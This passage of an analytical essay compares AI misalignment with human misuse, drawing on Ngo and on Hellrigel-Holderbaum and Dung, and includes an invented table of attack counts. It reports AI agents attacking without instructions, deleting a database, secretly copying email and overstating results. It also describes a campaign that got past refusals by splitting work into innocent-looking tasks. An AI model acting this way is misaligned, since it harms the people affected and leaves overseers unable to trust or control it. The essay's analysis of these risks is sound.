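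He adds that much of the technical work is also the same. Software that watches for misbehaving agents needs much of the same machinery as software that watches for malicious users. A misaligned model that behaves well until some condition is met resembles a model in which an attacker has hidden a backdoor, since in both cases a particular input drastically changes the model's behavior. Secret messages that one AI sends to make another misbehave resemble jailbreaks, the prompts people write to get round a model's safeguards.

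Ngo thinks that who is involved matters more for governments. He points out that the worst biological weapons have probably come from states, although people often discuss them as a danger from terrorists. A terrorist threat is a reason to keep powerful models out of public hands. But states will have the models anyway, so if they are the main threat, wide access could be better because it helps defenders. The problem of misalignment also varies with who is involved, since a misaligned system on one isolated server is very different from one that an army uses everywhere.

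Ngo proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of people and AI systems that tries to take power illegitimately. Outsiders could use the term without knowing whether the people or the AI systems were in charge.

The Hugging Face breach supports his view on defence. The company locked out the agents that were still active before it knew whose they were or whether a person had sent them. A hospital or a bank could respond the same way.

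Whether a person instructs the AI to attack matters a great deal for predicting how often attacks will happen. If every criminal gave up, deliberate attacks would stop, but the number of uninstructed ones would hardly change. The remedies also differ. Anthropic could ban the accounts behind GTG-1002, but OpenAI had no malicious customer to ban after the July breach and had to change its own tests and training.

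Ngo's replacement term, "misaligned coalition", also leaves out most of the recorded cases on both sides of the distinction. A fraudster with a cloned voice wants money, a schoolboy who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate is not trying to take power, and neither was the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. The term may suit the largest threats Ngo has in mind, but it cannot replace the distinction in a comparison of all the harm AI does over three years.

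### The trade-off between obedience and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish the risk of misalignment from the risk of misuse and argue that reducing one can increase the other. A person can use a very capable AI for a catastrophic plan only if they can control it. Someone who wanted to set up a totalitarian dictatorship, for example, could not rely on a system that ignored their orders or pursued its own ends. Aligning a system therefore reduces the risk that it will take power itself, but can make it more useful to an operator who wants to take power.

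GTG-1002 is a small example of the first half of this argument. The attackers in this espionage campaign had to check Claude's results because the model often overstated them. A more honest and reliable model would be better for nearly every customer, but it would also have helped these attackers more unless it refused the work.

A model can be aligned without obeying every user. Developers can train it to follow most instructions and refuse harmful ones, which aligns it with the developer, or with the public, against the user. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves conclude that the trade-off between alignment and preventing misuse depends on context, and that researchers have to investigate it case by case because it cannot be proved from the concepts alone.

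Some invented numbers show how it can go either way. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to help with an attack. It refuses half of them and does the job properly for 40% of the rest, which makes 200 attacks. Its agents also carry out 100 attacks that nobody asked for. The developer then trains it to follow instructions more reliably:

| | Attacks people ordered | Attacks nobody ordered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
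| Before training | 1,000 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 200 | 100 | 300 |
| More reliable, same refusals | 1,000 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 300 | 50 | 350 |
| More reliable, refuses 75% of attackers | 1,000 × 0.25 × 0.60 = 150 | 50 | 200 |

In the second row, training halves the uninstructed attacks but still leaves the world worse off. In the third, better refusals reverse the result. But refusals depend on the model recognising an attack, and GTG-1002 got round them by splitting its work into tasks that looked innocent. Refusals also don't protect against anyone who controls the training, including the developer and people who modify an open model on their own computers.

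The reverse trade-off can also occur. If OpenAI is right about why one of its agents wrote scripts to secretly copy email, training against prompt injection made the agent more likely to act without instructions. One uncertain case cannot show how common this is, but it suggests that developers should test for both risks whenever they change a model to reduce one.

Much misuse would still be possible even if alignment were solved. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* describes how people could use perfectly aligned systems to fight more destructive wars, build lasting dictatorships or spread cheap weapons that leave society permanently vulnerable. It considers war perhaps the most worrying, because new technologies have often proved destructive in war and AI-assisted biological and cyber weapons look feasible soon. It also counts reckless deployment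 by well-meaning people as misuse.

The Center also warns that efforts to prevent misaligned AI could produce tools for surveillance. This complicates Ngo's point that the same monitoring can catch both malicious users and misbehaving agents. A government could use a system that checks every request and action for signs of danger to find out which citizens had asked an AI how to organise a strike.
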